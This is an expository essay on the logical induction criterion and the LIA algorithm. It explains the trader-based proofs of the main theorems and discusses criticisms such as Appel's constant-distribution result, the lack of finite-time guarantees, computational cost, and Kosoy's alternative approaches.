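The logical induction criterion requires only that no efficiently computable trader can exploit the market. Garrabrant and colleagues derive each good property of logical inductors from it in the same way. They suppose that a market lacks the property, describe an efficiently computable trader that would exploit that market, and conclude that every logical inductor has the property. The theorems therefore apply to every logical inductor over a consistent theory, not just to LIA.

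### Why prices settle

The convergence theorem is that the price of every sentence φ approaches a limit, written P∞(φ). Suppose some price never settles. Since prices stay between 0 and 1, this one must fall below some level on infinitely many days and rise above some higher level on infinitely many others. Suppose the two levels are 40 and 60 cents. The obvious strategy is to buy a share below 40 cents and sell it above 60, for a profit of at least 20 cents each time.

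That strategy has two faults. First, its orders jump when the price crosses 40 or 60 cents, but a trader's orders must change continuously with the price. Second, if it buys every day the price is low, it might buy 10 shares in one slump, 100 in the next and 1,000 in the one after that. It profits on every batch, but the sum at risk grows without limit, so it does not count as exploiting the market.

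The repaired trader never owns more than one share. If it holds a fraction H of a share at the start of the day, its order is

(1 − H) × B − H × S,

where B and S depend only on the day's price. B is 1 at 40 cents or less, 0 at 45 cents or more, and changes evenly in between. S is 0 at 55 cents or less and 1 at 60 cents or more. One swing might go like this:

| Price | B | S | Order in shares | Shares held afterwards | Cash afterwards |
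|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42¢ | 0.6 | 0 | +0.6 | 0.6 | −25.2¢ |
| 38¢ | 1 | 0 | +0.4 | 1 | −40.4¢ |
| 50¢ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −40.4¢ |
| 58¢ | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.4 | −5.6¢ |
| 63¢ | 0 | 1 | −0.4 | 0 | +19.6¢ |

For the general proof, compare each trade with the middle price p. The trader buys only when the price is at least ε/2 below p, and sells only when it is at least ε/2 above. Let V be the total number of shares it has bought and sold so far. Since it never holds more than one share,

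cash ≥ (ε/2) × V − p.

Any share the trader still holds is worth at least nothing, so its net worth never falls below −p in any world. When the price is below p − ε, B equals 1 and the trader ends the day with exactly one share; when the price is above p + ε, S equals 1 and it ends the day with none. Both kinds of day recur forever, so V and the trader's cash grow without limit. The day's order formula consists of n copies of the same few lines, which a program can write out in polynomial time. An efficiently computable trader therefore exploits the market, so the market is not a logical inductor.

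The trader doesn't have to discover p and ε, because if a price failed to settle, some program on the infinite list of traders would already contain suitable values. The criterion rules out exploitation by any trader on that list. The proof also doesn't depend on whether φ is true, because the trader's profit is in cash and is therefore the same in every world.

### Coherence in the limit

The limiting prices make sense together if they form a probability distribution over all the consistent ways of completing the theory. Gaifman showed in 1964 that they do if they meet three conditions: theorems get 1, refutable sentences get 0, and when the theory proves that φ and ψ are not both true, the price of "φ or ψ" is the sum of their prices.

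Suppose the limit price of a theorem were 95 cents. A trader could wait until the deductive process had released enough to prove the theorem and the price had almost stopped moving, then buy a share every day and gain about 5 cents each time. Similarly, a trader could profit by selling shares of refutable sentences that stay too expensive. For the third condition, the trader buys whichever side of the equation is cheaper and sells the other. The two sides have the same value in every plausible world, so the trader keeps the difference in price.

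Coherence in the limit is not hard to achieve. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that an algorithm published by Abram Demski in 2012 already had it. A much cruder program could get at least the theorems right in the limit by giving every sentence probability 0 and changing this to 1 whenever it found a proof. The main attraction of logical induction is the probabilities it assigns to sentences before they are proved.

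### Beliefs that run ahead of proof

Let prg be a very slow program that outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although Peano arithmetic cannot prove that it does so for every input. For each particular n, the claim "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2" is a theorem, because running the program would prove it. The deductive process might need millions of days to prove such a claim, but a fast program can write the claims down one after another.

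Under the provability induction theorem, the price of the nth claim on day n approaches $1. If it kept dropping below 1 − ε, a trader could buy a share on one of those days, hold it until the deductive process confirmed the claim, collect a profit of at least ε, and repeat. It would never have more than a dollar at risk. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the source of the claims to the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often produced formulas without proofs, and the logical inductor to G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of them to start trusting the rest.

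Pairing claim n with day n is arbitrary. A fast program can generate the even-numbered claims as their own sequence, and the odd-numbered ones as another, so the inductor also learns to assign probabilities near 1 to two new claims a day. By the same reasoning, it learns to do this for claim n² by day n. The theorem gives no date by which any of this learning must begin.

A related theorem covers claims that are not all true. For each n, exactly one of "prg(n) = 0", "prg(n) = 1" and "prg(n) = 2" is true, and the inductor learns to set prices for the three that add up to about $1. If the prices added up to $1.06, a trader could sell one share of each and keep 6 cents whichever one paid out. The general version of the theorem covers any linear relation that a fast program can generate. For example, if exactly three claims in every group of seven are true, the seven prices will eventually add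 up to about $3, even if the inductor cannot tell which three are true.

The results are similar for questions about whether programs halt. Turing proved that no algorithm can answer all such questions. But if a fast program lists other programs that all halt, the inductor learns to give a probability near one to each of them halting, however long they run. If none of the listed programs halts and the theory cannot prove this, the inductor never becomes certain that they run forever, but it learns to give a probability near zero to their halting within f(n) steps, for any computable function f.

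### Ten per cent for a digit of π

Provability induction does not help with claims like "the nth digit of π is a 7", because some are true and others false, with no pattern that a fast reasoner can detect. Garrabrant and colleagues take n from the Ackermann function, which grows so quickly that the digits soon become infeasible to compute. They then need to define what counts as a detectable pattern.

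"Logical Induction" defines pseudorandomness by considering every selection of claims that an efficiently computable formula could make using market prices. A selection may include a claim partly, with a weight between 0 and 1, but the weights must add up to infinity. The claims are pseudorandom with frequency 10% if the weighted proportion of true claims tends to 10% in every selection. The theorem is that if the claims meet this definition, the price of the nth claim on day n approaches 10 cents.

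Suppose instead that the price kept falling to 7 cents, and a trader bought whenever it did. Its purchases are a selection of the permitted kind, so in the long run a tenth of its shares pay out $1, and it gains an average of 3 cents a share. The trader must also avoid piling up unsettled bets, so each day it spends a limited number of steps checking which old claims the deductive process has settled, and it never has more than one share's worth outstanding. This might slow it down enormously, but the criterion sets no time limit on exploitation. Provability induction is the special case in which the frequency is 100%.

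The theorem assumes that the digits of π are pseudorandom and does not prove it. If a fast method for predicting the digits existed, some trader would use it and 10 cents would be the wrong price.

Claims can be unpredictable without being true at a stable frequency. Suppose the first claim is true if one remote digit of π is even, the next 10 are all true if a second digit is even, the next 100 depend on a third digit in the same way, the next 1,000 on a fourth, and so on. A sensible reasoner gives each claim a probability of 50%. If the fourth digit is even, at least 90% of the first 1,111 claims are true. If the fifth is then odd, at most 10% of the first 11,111 are. The proportion can keep swinging like this forever. A stronger version of the theorem handles this problem with a solution from MIRI's April 2016 work on delayed answers. It tests frequencies only on selections of claims spaced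 far enough apart that each answer arrives before the next claim is chosen, and it yields the right price of 50 cents.

Calibration has the same complication. Among the claims that a logical inductor prices at about 80 cents, the proportion that are true converges to about 80% if it converges at all. Otherwise, it still returns to about 80% infinitely often, but may be far from it in between. A forecaster can also fake calibration, for example by quoting 80% for a few claims it knows are true to raise a poor average. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove the stronger result that no selection of the permitted kind picks out claims that the inductor persistently prices too high or too low, as long as either the proportion of true claims in the selection converges or a fast program can check each answer before the next prediction is due.

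### Sentences that no proof will settle

If the theory neither proves nor refutes φ, then P∞(φ) is strictly between 0 and 1 by the non-dogmatism theorem. Suppose instead that the price of φ sank towards zero. A trader with one dollar could buy a share when the price fell below 50 cents, another when it fell below 25 cents, and so on, halving the threshold each time. It would never spend more than $1 in total, but its number of shares would grow without limit. The deductive process never rules out φ, so in some plausible world every share is worth $1.

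Unlike the trader in the convergence proof, this one may never make any money, since φ might be false of the actual whole numbers. Under the criterion, the trader still exploits the market because its gains are unlimited in a world that remains plausible forever.

A stronger theorem applies to theories with infinitely many axioms. If a program can list the axioms and they are consistent with what the deductive process outputs, the limit beliefs give positive probability to all of them being true together. For a single sentence φ that is consistent with that output, the minimum probability is higher when φ is simpler. If the shortest program that prints φ is about k bits long, the limit probability of φ is at least C × 2^(−k), where C is the same for every sentence.

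This also lets a logical inductor predict sequences of observations, as Solomonoff's ideal predictor does. If the language includes an endless supply of symbols that don't appear in the axioms, they can stand for the zeros and ones of a stream of observations. The limit beliefs then give every finite string of observations at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff's predictor gives it. The converse is false, because the limit beliefs give positive probability to the stream encoding a complete, consistent extension of Peano arithmetic, while Solomonoff's predictor gives this zero probability.

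The inductor can also take in new assumptions. Its conditional probability for φ given ψ is the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ, and these ratios form a logical inductor for the theory with ψ added. On any given day, a ratio may exceed 100%, because the market's prices for conjunctions may not yet be consistent. For example, "φ and ψ" might be priced at 12 cents and ψ at 1 cent, giving a conditional probability of 1,200%. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore cap the ratio at 100%.

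### Knowing and trusting itself

Peano arithmetic can describe any computation, so some of its sentences are about the market's own prices. Given a series of claims of the form "today's price of φ is between 60 and 70 cents", a logical inductor learns to assign probabilities near 1 when the price is inside the range and near 0 when it is outside. The theorem does not cover prices within a small margin of the range's edges, though this margin shrinks towards zero. Sentences that refer to their own price, like χ, cause trouble within this margin.

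To state what an inductor expects of its later beliefs, Garrabrant and colleagues define the expected value of an unknown quantity X between 0 and 1. On day n it is

Eₙ(X) = (1/n) × [Pₙ(X > 0) + Pₙ(X > 1/n) + … + Pₙ(X > (n − 1)/n)].

The theorem shows that the inductor's current price for a sentence φ comes to agree with its current expectation of φ's price on a later day. For example, it will not keep assigning φ a probability of 30% while expecting to assign it 60% tomorrow.

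An arbitrage shows why. Suppose φ costs 30 cents and a bundle of shares paying out the later price of φ costs 60 cents. A trader buys φ and sells the bundle. On the later day, the trader sells φ for its new price q, owes q on the bundle, and keeps 30 cents whatever q is.

By the self-trust theorem, roughly, a logical inductor that conditions on its later giving φ a probability above 95% now gives φ a probability of at least about 95%. The cutoff has to be gradual, because φ can refer to the inductor's own later probabilities. For example, let φ be "the inductor will give φ a probability below 50% on that later day". Given that the later probability will be exactly 50%, φ is false, so the inductor should not defer to its later self, and it gives φ a probability near zero. Given only that the later probability will be extremely close to 50%, it gives φ a probability of about 50%.

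### Strong is not the same as right

Garrabrant and colleagues argue for the criterion mainly from these theorems, which show that it implies desiderata 2 to 11. They compare this to the case for probability theory, where a reasoner who avoids Dutch books also gains many other good properties.

A condition may imply many good properties just because it is very strong. The condition "have exactly the prices that LIA produces with this numbering of the traders" also implies desiderata 2 to 11, and nobody would propose it as a definition of good reasoning. A criterion that allowed traders exponential time instead of polynomial time would imply them too, because the market would have to withstand all the original traders and more. The theorems give no reason to prefer the published criterion to either of these.

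The original Dutch book argument shows that a bookie can make a book against someone if and only if their probabilities are incoherent. The theorems about logical inductors mostly show only that the criterion implies the properties. The 2016 paper does not prove that a reasoner with properties 2 to 11 must meet the criterion, or that the criterion is the weakest condition with these consequences. The three question marks in Critch's table were in a column for minimal sufficient conditions, and Critch listed finding such conditions as future work.

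The argument still has some force. A condition that is impossible to satisfy implies every property on a list, but LIA shows that the criterion can be satisfied. The criterion also changed some opinions about the list. Critch reported that a gambler who wants to avoid exploitation needs less calibration than one might think, apparently only on bets that settle quickly enough. The gambler also doesn't need built-in rules of coherence, because a gambler can and must learn to imitate whatever rules settle the bets. Someone who had worked backwards from the list to the criterion would have been unlikely to discover this.

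Another test is whether the criterion accepts everything it should. The Alignment Forum post *the set of logical inductors is not convex* gives an example of two logical inductors whose average is not a logical inductor. The average ought to be one, since the average of two coherent probability distributions is coherent. Let P be any logical inductor, and for each n let φₙ be the sentence "P's price for this sentence on day n is below 50 cents". P's prices for these sentences approach 50 cents. The second inductor, P′, is built by LIA's method, but its traders have enough time to calculate P's prices. They can therefore work out whether each φₙ is true, so P′'s prices approach $1 for the true sentences and zero for the false ones.

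The average of the two prices is about 75 cents when φₙ is true and 25 cents when it is false. A trader far too slow to calculate P's prices can therefore tell from the average whether φₙ is true, buy at 75 cents or sell at 25, and gain about 25 cents either way. It seems right that the average fails the criterion, since anyone could see that a reasoner with these prices is underconfident. The criterion does not single out one correct set of beliefs, however, because P and P′ both meet it even though their prices for φₙ on day n continue to differ by about 50 cents for every n.

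### A perfect reasoner that fails the test

Alex Appel, who posts as Diffractor, found a more troubling exclusion in 2018. In *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*, Appel considers a reasoner who holds the limit beliefs P∞ from the first day. No computer could do this, but the definition of exploitation applies to any sequence of prices. The reasoner fails the criterion even though it is perfectly coherent and immediately certain of every theorem.

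Suppose the axioms leave open the results of an endless series of coin tosses. The first m tosses have 2^m possible results, each described by a sentence. Exactly one of these sentences is true, so coherent prices for them add up to $1, and at least one sentence costs no more than 2^(−m) dollars.

The trader goes through all the sentences in order. Each day it sells everything it holds and spends $1 on the next sentence. Prices never change, so it always gets its dollar back. At stage 10 it will reach a sentence that costs less than a tenth of a cent, and its dollar will buy at least 1,024 shares. In a plausible world where that sentence is true, the trader is at least $1,023 ahead. At stage 20 it can be more than $1 million ahead. The trader exploits the market because its plausible gains have no limit and it can never lose more than $1.

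These gains can all occur in one world. If each toss continues the sequence in the lower-priced way, the sequence's price at least halves at every step, so the trader's net worth in that world reaches higher and higher peaks. Peano arithmetic has no coin tosses, but sentences it cannot decide can take their place. Appel first used statements about consistency. A commenter pointed out that some of these imply others, which rules out certain combinations, and suggested self-referential sentences instead.

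A logical inductor avoids this trap because its prices move. When the trader reaches a sentence that would be very cheap in the limit, it may have to pay more than the limit price, or it may sell the next day for less than it paid. With enough of these resale losses, the trader's possible losses would no longer be bounded.

Appel concluded that the criterion appears too strong. It seems to restrict how prices approach the limit rather than the limit itself. Appel divided the proofs in the 2016 paper into two groups. Some, like the convergence proof, depend on traders who gain in every possible world. Others, like the non-dogmatism proof, depend on traders who buy an underpriced sentence and gain in some possible world. The puzzle concerns the second group. The world in which Appel's trader does so well has no finite description. If a program could list that world's coin tosses, the stronger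 non-dogmatism theorem would keep the prices above some fixed minimum. It may be unreasonable to demand protection against a world that nobody could specify.

Appel suggested two ways to weaken the definition of exploitation. One is to count a trader's unlimited gains only if the worlds where it makes them have positive probability under some suitable measure. The other is to require that the trader's net worth grow towards infinity and stay high, because the trader in the example is usually down $1 and only occasionally far ahead.

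The commenter sketched an argument that the second change would not help. A trader can look for sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … such that the first n of them together cost at most 2^(−n) dollars, and spend 2^(−n) dollars on that combination. If a choice turns out too expensive, the trader sells the shares for what it paid and tries another sentence. It spends at most $1 in total and gets at least one share of every combination, so if all the sentences are true, its wealth grows forever without falling. The commenter thought making the orders continuous would be routine but did not write out the details.

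Demski, who proposed the 2012 algorithm, replied in a 2021 discussion that the result was puzzling but "far from damning". The worry presumably comes from the intuition that learning should lead towards a state of maximal knowledge that passes the test. Demski answered that logical inductors satisfy this intuition in another way, because they come to trust their later opinions more than their present ones.

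In the more substantial second half of the reply, Demski said that constant beliefs can satisfy a weaker criterion, and that the difference between this criterion and the original disappears if one judges methods instead of individual sequences of prices. A method is any rule, computable or not, that turns the history of a deductive process into prices. Any method that meets the weaker criterion for every deductive process also meets the original one for every deductive process. Demski gave Sam Eisenstat most of the credit for the proof.

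Constant beliefs would fail the universal test. If the deductive process starts to output the results of the coin tosses, a reasoner with fixed prices still sells "the first toss was heads" for 50 cents after the process has confirmed it, so a trader can buy a share every day at a guaranteed profit. P∞ does well only on the theory it was prepared for. Demski called this replacing induction with "simple foreknowledge" and thought the 2016 paper should have made the universal version its criterion. LIA would still qualify, since it accepts any deductive process as input.

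If the theorem is correct, it is a good answer to Appel, but Demski was recalling it from memory and warned that it might need further technical assumptions. Demski agreed that it should be written up, and when someone later asked whether it had been, answered "not yet". Even a published proof would show only that one weakening makes no difference to universal methods, not that the criterion is the weakest one that yields the desiderata. The published criterion is also hard to accept as a complete definition of good beliefs, because it rejects the beliefs that every logical inductor approaches.

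### Finding a theory for old facts

Desideratum 17 is that a new theory should gain credit for explaining facts already known, as Einstein's did for the orbit of Mercury. An ideal Bayesian never has to come up with a new hypothesis, because it keeps track of every hypothesis from the start. In 1983 the philosophers Daniel Garber and Richard Jeffrey each speculated that a solution to the problem of logical omniscience would help account for this kind of credit.

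Garrabrant and colleagues see "a weak sense" in which logical inductors solve the problem. Over time, logical inductors get better at recognising patterns in data they already have. LIA adds a trader every day, and a new trader may be the first to detect a pattern in sentences that the deductive process settled long ago. If the pattern continues, the trader makes money and the prices come to reflect the pattern.

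LIA gives the trader no credit, though, for bets it would have won before it started, and its weight depends on its position in the list. Old evidence can still count if a trader uses it directly, for instance by testing many hypotheses against the settled sentences each day and betting on whichever fits best. The credit then comes from that trader's own method of comparing theories, which the criterion does not specify.

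A full solution would also explain how to come up with the theory, which was the hard part of Einstein's work. Logical inductors help little with this. LIA finds new theories by brute force, as TradingFirm works through the list of traders in an arbitrary order.

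## What is guaranteed after a finite amount of thinking

LIA's list eventually reaches every efficiently computable trader, and all the theorems about logical inductors depend on this eventual coverage. Someone who needs an answer today would have to rely on today's prices, and the criterion alone guarantees nothing about them.

### Ruining the first 10^100 days

If P is a logical inductor, then so is a market Q that prices "1 + 1 = 3" at $1 and every other sentence at $0 for the first 10^100 days, and copies P's prices after that. The universe is only about 5 × 10^12 days old, so Q's prices are nonsense for far longer than anyone could wait. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a market's prices on finitely many days never affects whether it meets the logical induction criterion, a property they call closure under finite perturbations.

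The proof turns any efficiently computable trader T that exploits Q into one that exploits P. The two markets have the same prices after day 10^100, but T's order formulas can't simply be reused against P because they may refer to earlier prices. For instance, T might buy 1 + x shares of some sentence every day, where x is that sentence's price on day 1. Because the day-1 price differs between the markets, the copied formula would place different orders forever. The new trader therefore replaces every reference to an early price with the corresponding price in Q. The table of these prices may be enormous, but it is finite and doesn't grow with the day number, so the new trader still runs in polynomial time.

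From then on, the new trader makes the same trades against P that T makes against Q. Their fortunes can differ only by what they gained or lost in the early days, which is a fixed sum. If T bought a million shares of "1 + 1 = 2" for nothing on each of those days, it made 10^106 dollars that the new trader missed. But T's fortune grows without limit, so a fortune 10^106 dollars smaller does too. The fixed difference also keeps the new trader's losses bounded. The new trader therefore exploits P, which contradicts the assumption that P is a logical inductor.

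Even if a proof of the 87,653rd digit of π takes a million days to arrive, Q still assigns probability 0 to all ten possible values for an extremely long time afterwards. The theorem that gives 10% for such claims is about an infinite sequence of digits, and it allows any finite number of exceptions. So the criterion never implies that 10% is the right probability for this digit on any particular day.

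Cromwell's rule is the advice never to assign probability 0 or 1 to anything that logic leaves open. The statistician Dennis Lindley named it after Oliver Cromwell's plea to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". The natural extension would forbid those probabilities for any sentence that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that logical inductors break this extended rule. A logical inductor may for a while assign probability 1 to the claim that Euclid's fifth postulate follows from the first four, provided that it eventually corrects the error.

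The freedom to change prices on finitely many days is useful in proofs. A conditional probability given ψ has the price of ψ in its denominator, and that price might be close to zero on some days. If ψ is consistent with the theory, this can happen on only finitely many days. To prove that conditional probabilities form a logical inductor, Garrabrant and colleagues reset the price to $1 on those days.

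Appel's perfectly coherent reasoner, who is certain of every theorem from the first day, fails the criterion, while Q passes. This is awkward for a definition of good reasoning. A defender could point out that computer scientists accept a similar limitation, since an algorithm can run in polynomial time and still be too slow to be useful on any input it will ever be given. But computer scientists can also compare two algorithms on inputs of ordinary size, whereas the criterion offers no way to compare two logical inductors after a year.

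### Why no inductor comes with a deadline

Closure under finite perturbations does not rule out a bound on how long some well-designed inductor's beliefs take to converge. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that one kind of bound is impossible for every inductor.

Suppose that P is a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic and that a program f supplies deadlines. Given a sentence φ and a margin ε, the program returns a day f(φ, ε) with this property: if φ is a theorem, its price is above 1 − ε on every later day. If f(φ, 0.01) were 5,000, for example, and φ were a theorem, φ would cost more than 99 cents from day 5,001 onwards. Anyone with such a program could find out whether an arbitrary sentence φ is provable by running two searches side by side:

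1. Go through all possible proofs, looking for a proof of φ.
2. Go through all whole numbers b and all days n later than f(φ, 1/b), looking for a day when φ costs 1 − 1/b or less.

If φ is provable, the first search finds a proof, and the second never finds anything because the deadlines are reliable. If φ is not provable, the first search never ends, but the non-dogmatism theorem implies that the price of φ has a limit below $1. If that limit is 97 cents, for example, then b = 50 gives a threshold of 98 cents. The price eventually stays below 98 cents, so the second search finds a day past the deadline on which φ is priced below the threshold. Exactly one of the searches therefore succeeds, and which one it is shows whether φ is provable.

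But a program that decided which sentences Peano arithmetic proves would also decide which programs halt, by testing sentences of the form "this program halts". Turing's theorem rules that out, so f cannot be a program.

The argument applies to any computable reasoner, with or without traders, whose probabilities approach 1 for theorems and stay away from 1 for everything else. The crude method of assigning 0 to every sentence until a proof is found has the same limitation, so it would be unfair to count this against logical induction in particular.

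The same obstacle affects the theorem about series of provable claims. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a logical inductor learns to believe such a series "in a timely manner", by which they mean only that for each margin of error there is some day N after which the nth price on day n is within the margin. The definition puts no restriction on N, and no program could calculate N from a description of the series and the margin. A fast program can generate the series φ, φ, φ, …, so a program that calculated N for every series would supply a deadline for each single theorem, and the two searches would work again.

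### Which rates remain possible

A deadline may still exist if it can depend on when the proof arrives. For LIA, a trader at position k in the list with a budget of b dollars can never gain more than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. A slightly different kind of bound follows from this limit.

Suppose the deductive process releases φ on day m. Consider a trader that from day m onwards buys one share of φ whenever the price is 1 − ε or less, and tapers its order to nothing as the price rises to 1 − ε/2. Every plausible world values the share at $1, so the trader never loses money and a $1 budget never constrains it. It gains at least ε on each day that φ is underpriced by ε or more. Once it has started trading, there can therefore be at most

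3 × 2^(k+1) / ε

such days. If the trader were 20th on the list and ε were 10 cents, the number would be about 63 million. Anyone could work out this number in advance from the proof date, the sentence and the margin. It limits how many bad days there are without giving the date of the last one. There is no conflict with the impossibility proof, because nobody can compute the proof date of a sentence that may have no proof.

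The numbers are worse for beliefs that run ahead of proof. The trader in the 2016 argument about series of theorems holds at most one unsettled share at a time, so it must wait for each proof before betting again. If it were also 20th on the list, and each proof took a million days, the same calculation would allow LIA 63 million mistaken sales, each a million days apart. Garrabrant and colleagues say that they chose their traders to make the proofs easy, and that a cleverer trader would profit faster. Even so, such a market can outpace deduction only after deduction has settled enough bets to reward the right traders.

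Claims about digits of π are a more hopeful case. A program can settle each of them by calculation, so the halting problem does not rule out an inductor that meets computable deadlines for them. Garrabrant and colleagues also expect a trade-off between how long an inductor takes to calculate each day's prices and how many days the prices take to approach their limits. A "day" has no fixed length, so a reasoner who does more work in each may need fewer of them. They leave it to others to measure the trade-off.

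### Choices that shape early beliefs

The probabilities LIA assigns on an early day depend on three choices its designer has to make, and the criterion gives little guidance on any of them.

The first design choice is the class of traders. Tightening their time limit reduces the computation needed to run the market but makes it miss more patterns. A designer could also restrict the formulas traders use to place orders. Garrabrant and colleagues mention piecewise-linear orders.

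How soon prices become accurate can also depend on the deductive process, which could be a theorem prover or a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to an official database. Suppose two processes eventually release the same theorems, but one releases no facts about π until day 10^50. A logical inductor exists for each. Under the slower process, a trader that has calculated a digit correctly gets no credit for its bet until day 10^50, unless it can sell its shares at a profit before then. The prices of digits can therefore stay poor for much longer.

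The starting weights have the largest effect on the numbers. LIA gives the trader at position k, with budget b, a weight of 2^(−k−b), and the order of the list is arbitrary. If the list runs from the shortest program to the longest, about a million programs come before any 20-bit program, so a trader that needs a 20-bit program starts with a weight of roughly 2^(−1,000,000). Solomonoff's method would give a 20-bit hypothesis a weight of about 2^(−20).

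LIA does not need weights that shrink this fast. The proof that it is a logical inductor works whenever the losses of all the budgeted copies add up to a finite sum, so the designer could replace 2^(−k) with 1/(k(k + 1)), which also sums to 1. The 20th trader with a $5 budget could then gain at most about $40,000 instead of $100 million, and a market that mispriced "1 + 1 = 2" by 50 cents would have to correct itself within about 81,000 such days instead of 200 million. Both versions meet the criterion, but the second is plainly better for anyone who needs results sooner, at least if the useful traders come early in the list.

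In Bayesian terms, the weights are a prior, the degree of trust that a reasoner starts with. Garrabrant and colleagues choose one that makes the construction work but do not say what a good one would be. Solomonoff's method has a milder form of this problem, because the length of a hypothesis depends on the programming language. The choice of weights can have a lasting effect on the prices of sentences that the theory never settles, because the criterion keeps those prices strictly between 0 and 1 in the limit but does not determine them.

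### Where the computing time goes

LIA falls so far short of desideratum 14, efficiency, that no faster computer would close the gap. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that its exact running time isn't defined, because it depends on the order in which LIA lists traders and tries fractions as prices.

The search for prices is the most obvious computational burden. On day 10, MarketMaker has to find a list of prices at which the combined trader gains no more than 2^(−10) dollars, about a tenth of a cent, in any world. Suppose that ten sentences are for sale and that it tries prices in steps of 2^(−10) dollars. There are about 10^30 possible lists, and it has to check each one in the 1,024 worlds that ten sentences allow. A machine that made a billion billion checks a second might need about 40 million years to finish. Orders that react sharply to prices would require finer steps.

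Each check itself takes a lot of computation. Once Budgeter has scaled an order, the order's formula can contain a term for each of the 1,024 worlds. TradingFirm also has to handle each budget separately, up to the largest amount that any trader could have lost so far. That amount can be huge, because a trader needs very little time to write down an order for 10^n shares on day n. On day 10, one such trader would make the firm consider about ten billion budgets.

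Even the standard deductive process is computationally infeasible if it tests every possible proof. With an alphabet of 20 symbols, there are about 10^130 strings of 100 characters to examine by day 100. LIA accepts any computable deductive process, so a practical theorem prover could replace this one, but the rest of LIA's computation would remain.

A Python version of LIA accompanies a tutorial for programmers. It includes the price search, the budgets and the weighted sum of traders, but the user must supply the traders because a list of all programs would make even a small test impractical. The worked example uses three sentences, including "Socrates is a man" and "Socrates is mortal". Its trader buys one share of the first sentence when the price is clearly below 80 cents, and gradually reduces the order to zero around that price. On the first update, the program finds a price of 80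 cents, where the trader buys nothing.

The code shows that the parts fit together, but it is no evidence of how well LIA would learn, because the author wrote the 80-cent figure into the only trader. It also protects the prices only against traders that the user thinks of, so the example runs a reduced version of LIA without the guarantee that defines a logical inductor.

### Is logic already the ideal?

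One commenter on the 2016 result objected to seeking an ideal theory of logical uncertainty. The commenter argued that probability theory is the perfect theory of ordinary uncertainty, with approximations to it a separate subject, and that the perfect theory for logical questions is logic, which gives every theorem its correct status. On this view, a theory of logical uncertainty should explain how to reason when the perfect method can't be carried out, and describing another idealised reasoner with endless time doesn't do that.

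The commenter imagined a prophet who always predicts tomorrow's weather correctly. Probability theory requires a prior over all the ways the prophet might be doing this. Nobody can hold such a prior in their head, yet anybody would trust the prophet after ten years of correct forecasts. The commenter suspected that a good theory of this kind of trust would cover both weather and mathematics, and might not look much like probability theory.

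Logical induction does better on this example than the objection suggests. A trader can bet on the prophet's forecasts without any model of where they come from, and if they keep coming true, the trader makes enough money to move the prices. LIA therefore learns from a track record in the way the commenter wanted. But the criterion doesn't specify how much to trust the prophet at any given time. Even after the prophet has made about 3,650 correct forecasts over ten years, a logical inductor may assign any probability to the next one.

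In response to worries about practicality, Garrabrant and colleagues say that Solomonoff's method was useful too, although nobody can run it. They also mention variational autoencoders, a machine-learning technique whose inventors could explain what it approximates by relating it to Bayesian inference. They argue that designers of reliable systems will find their work easier if they can relate their shortcuts to an algorithm known to behave well in principle.

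The comparison is fair about computability. Limiting the running time of its hypotheses makes Solomonoff's method computable, and removing the time limit on its traders makes a market like LIA's uncomputable. But Solomonoff's theory has a guarantee that the criterion lacks. For each hypothesis, his predictor gives any sequence of observations at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the hypothesis gives it. As Kusum (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, the evidence can therefore never favour a hypothesis over the predictor by more than a bounded amount. For a hypothesis with a weight of 2^(−20), the bound is a factor of about a million, whether there have been ten observations or ten billion. An engineer designing an approximation can aim for a guarantee like that.

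LIA's limit on each trader's gains is the same type of guarantee, but much looser. The reply is therefore a more convincing defence of the algorithm than of the criterion. If someone builds a useful method from logical induction, they are more likely to start from the weighted market with its budgets than from the criterion, because the market comes with numbers a designer could try to improve.

### Kosoy's two alternatives

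Kosoy, who pointed out the connection with defensive forecasting, has developed two other approaches to reasoning with limited powers. One puts the time limit on the reasoner itself. Computer scientists often accept approximate answers to optimisation problems, such as a delivery route at most 10% longer than the shortest. The answer to a yes-or-no question cannot be 10% away from "yes", so Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, a project on which Appel also worked, treats the unknown answer as a random quantity and has a fast program estimate its expected value.

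A fast program can tell whether some very large numbers have an even number of prime factors. For other numbers it can't, and it might output a probability of 0.5. Kosoy judges such programs, called estimators, using average-case complexity theory, which studies how well algorithms do on questions drawn at random instead of on the hardest ones. Roughly, an estimator is optimal if no other polynomial-time program does noticeably better on average. Kosoy proves that optimal estimators exist under certain conditions and that they share many properties with ordinary probabilities.

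This is a gain over LIA, which has no time limit of its own. However, every probability now belongs to a question drawn from some distribution. An estimator can be good on average over the digits of π up to some position, but "good on average" has no meaning for the 87,653rd digit alone, and the choice of distribution partly takes over the role of a prior. Guarantees in this branch of complexity theory also usually describe behavior as the questions grow larger, so they do not establish how good an estimate is at one particular size.

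The second approach starts from partial knowledge. In a stream of bits, for example, every even-numbered bit might repeat the one before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no pattern anyone can describe. A forecaster who has noticed the repetition knows something useful but has no complete theory of the stream. An incomplete model expresses this knowledge as a set of probability distributions, with no preference among them. Here the set contains every distribution under which the even bits repeat.

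*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy 2017) uses a market to combine a list of such models. Suppose the market gives only a 40% chance that the second bit will repeat the first. A gambler who believes the incomplete model can pay 40 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the bit repeats, and expects to gain 60 cents under every distribution in the model's set. The Hahn–Banach theorem, a standard result in geometry, guarantees such a bet whenever the forecast lies outside a model's set. The market sets its prices so that the gamblers make no net profit as a group, much as LIA does with its traders. Kosoy's main theorem is that if one of the models is correct, the forecasts converge to agreement with it.

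The gamblers in Kosoy's setting come from explicit models, so when one succeeds, it is clearer than in LIA what the market has learnt. But the setting is a stream of observations, so it leaves out the problem of sentences whose proofs arrive millions of days later or never. The main theorem is again about convergence, which by itself does not bound how long convergence takes.

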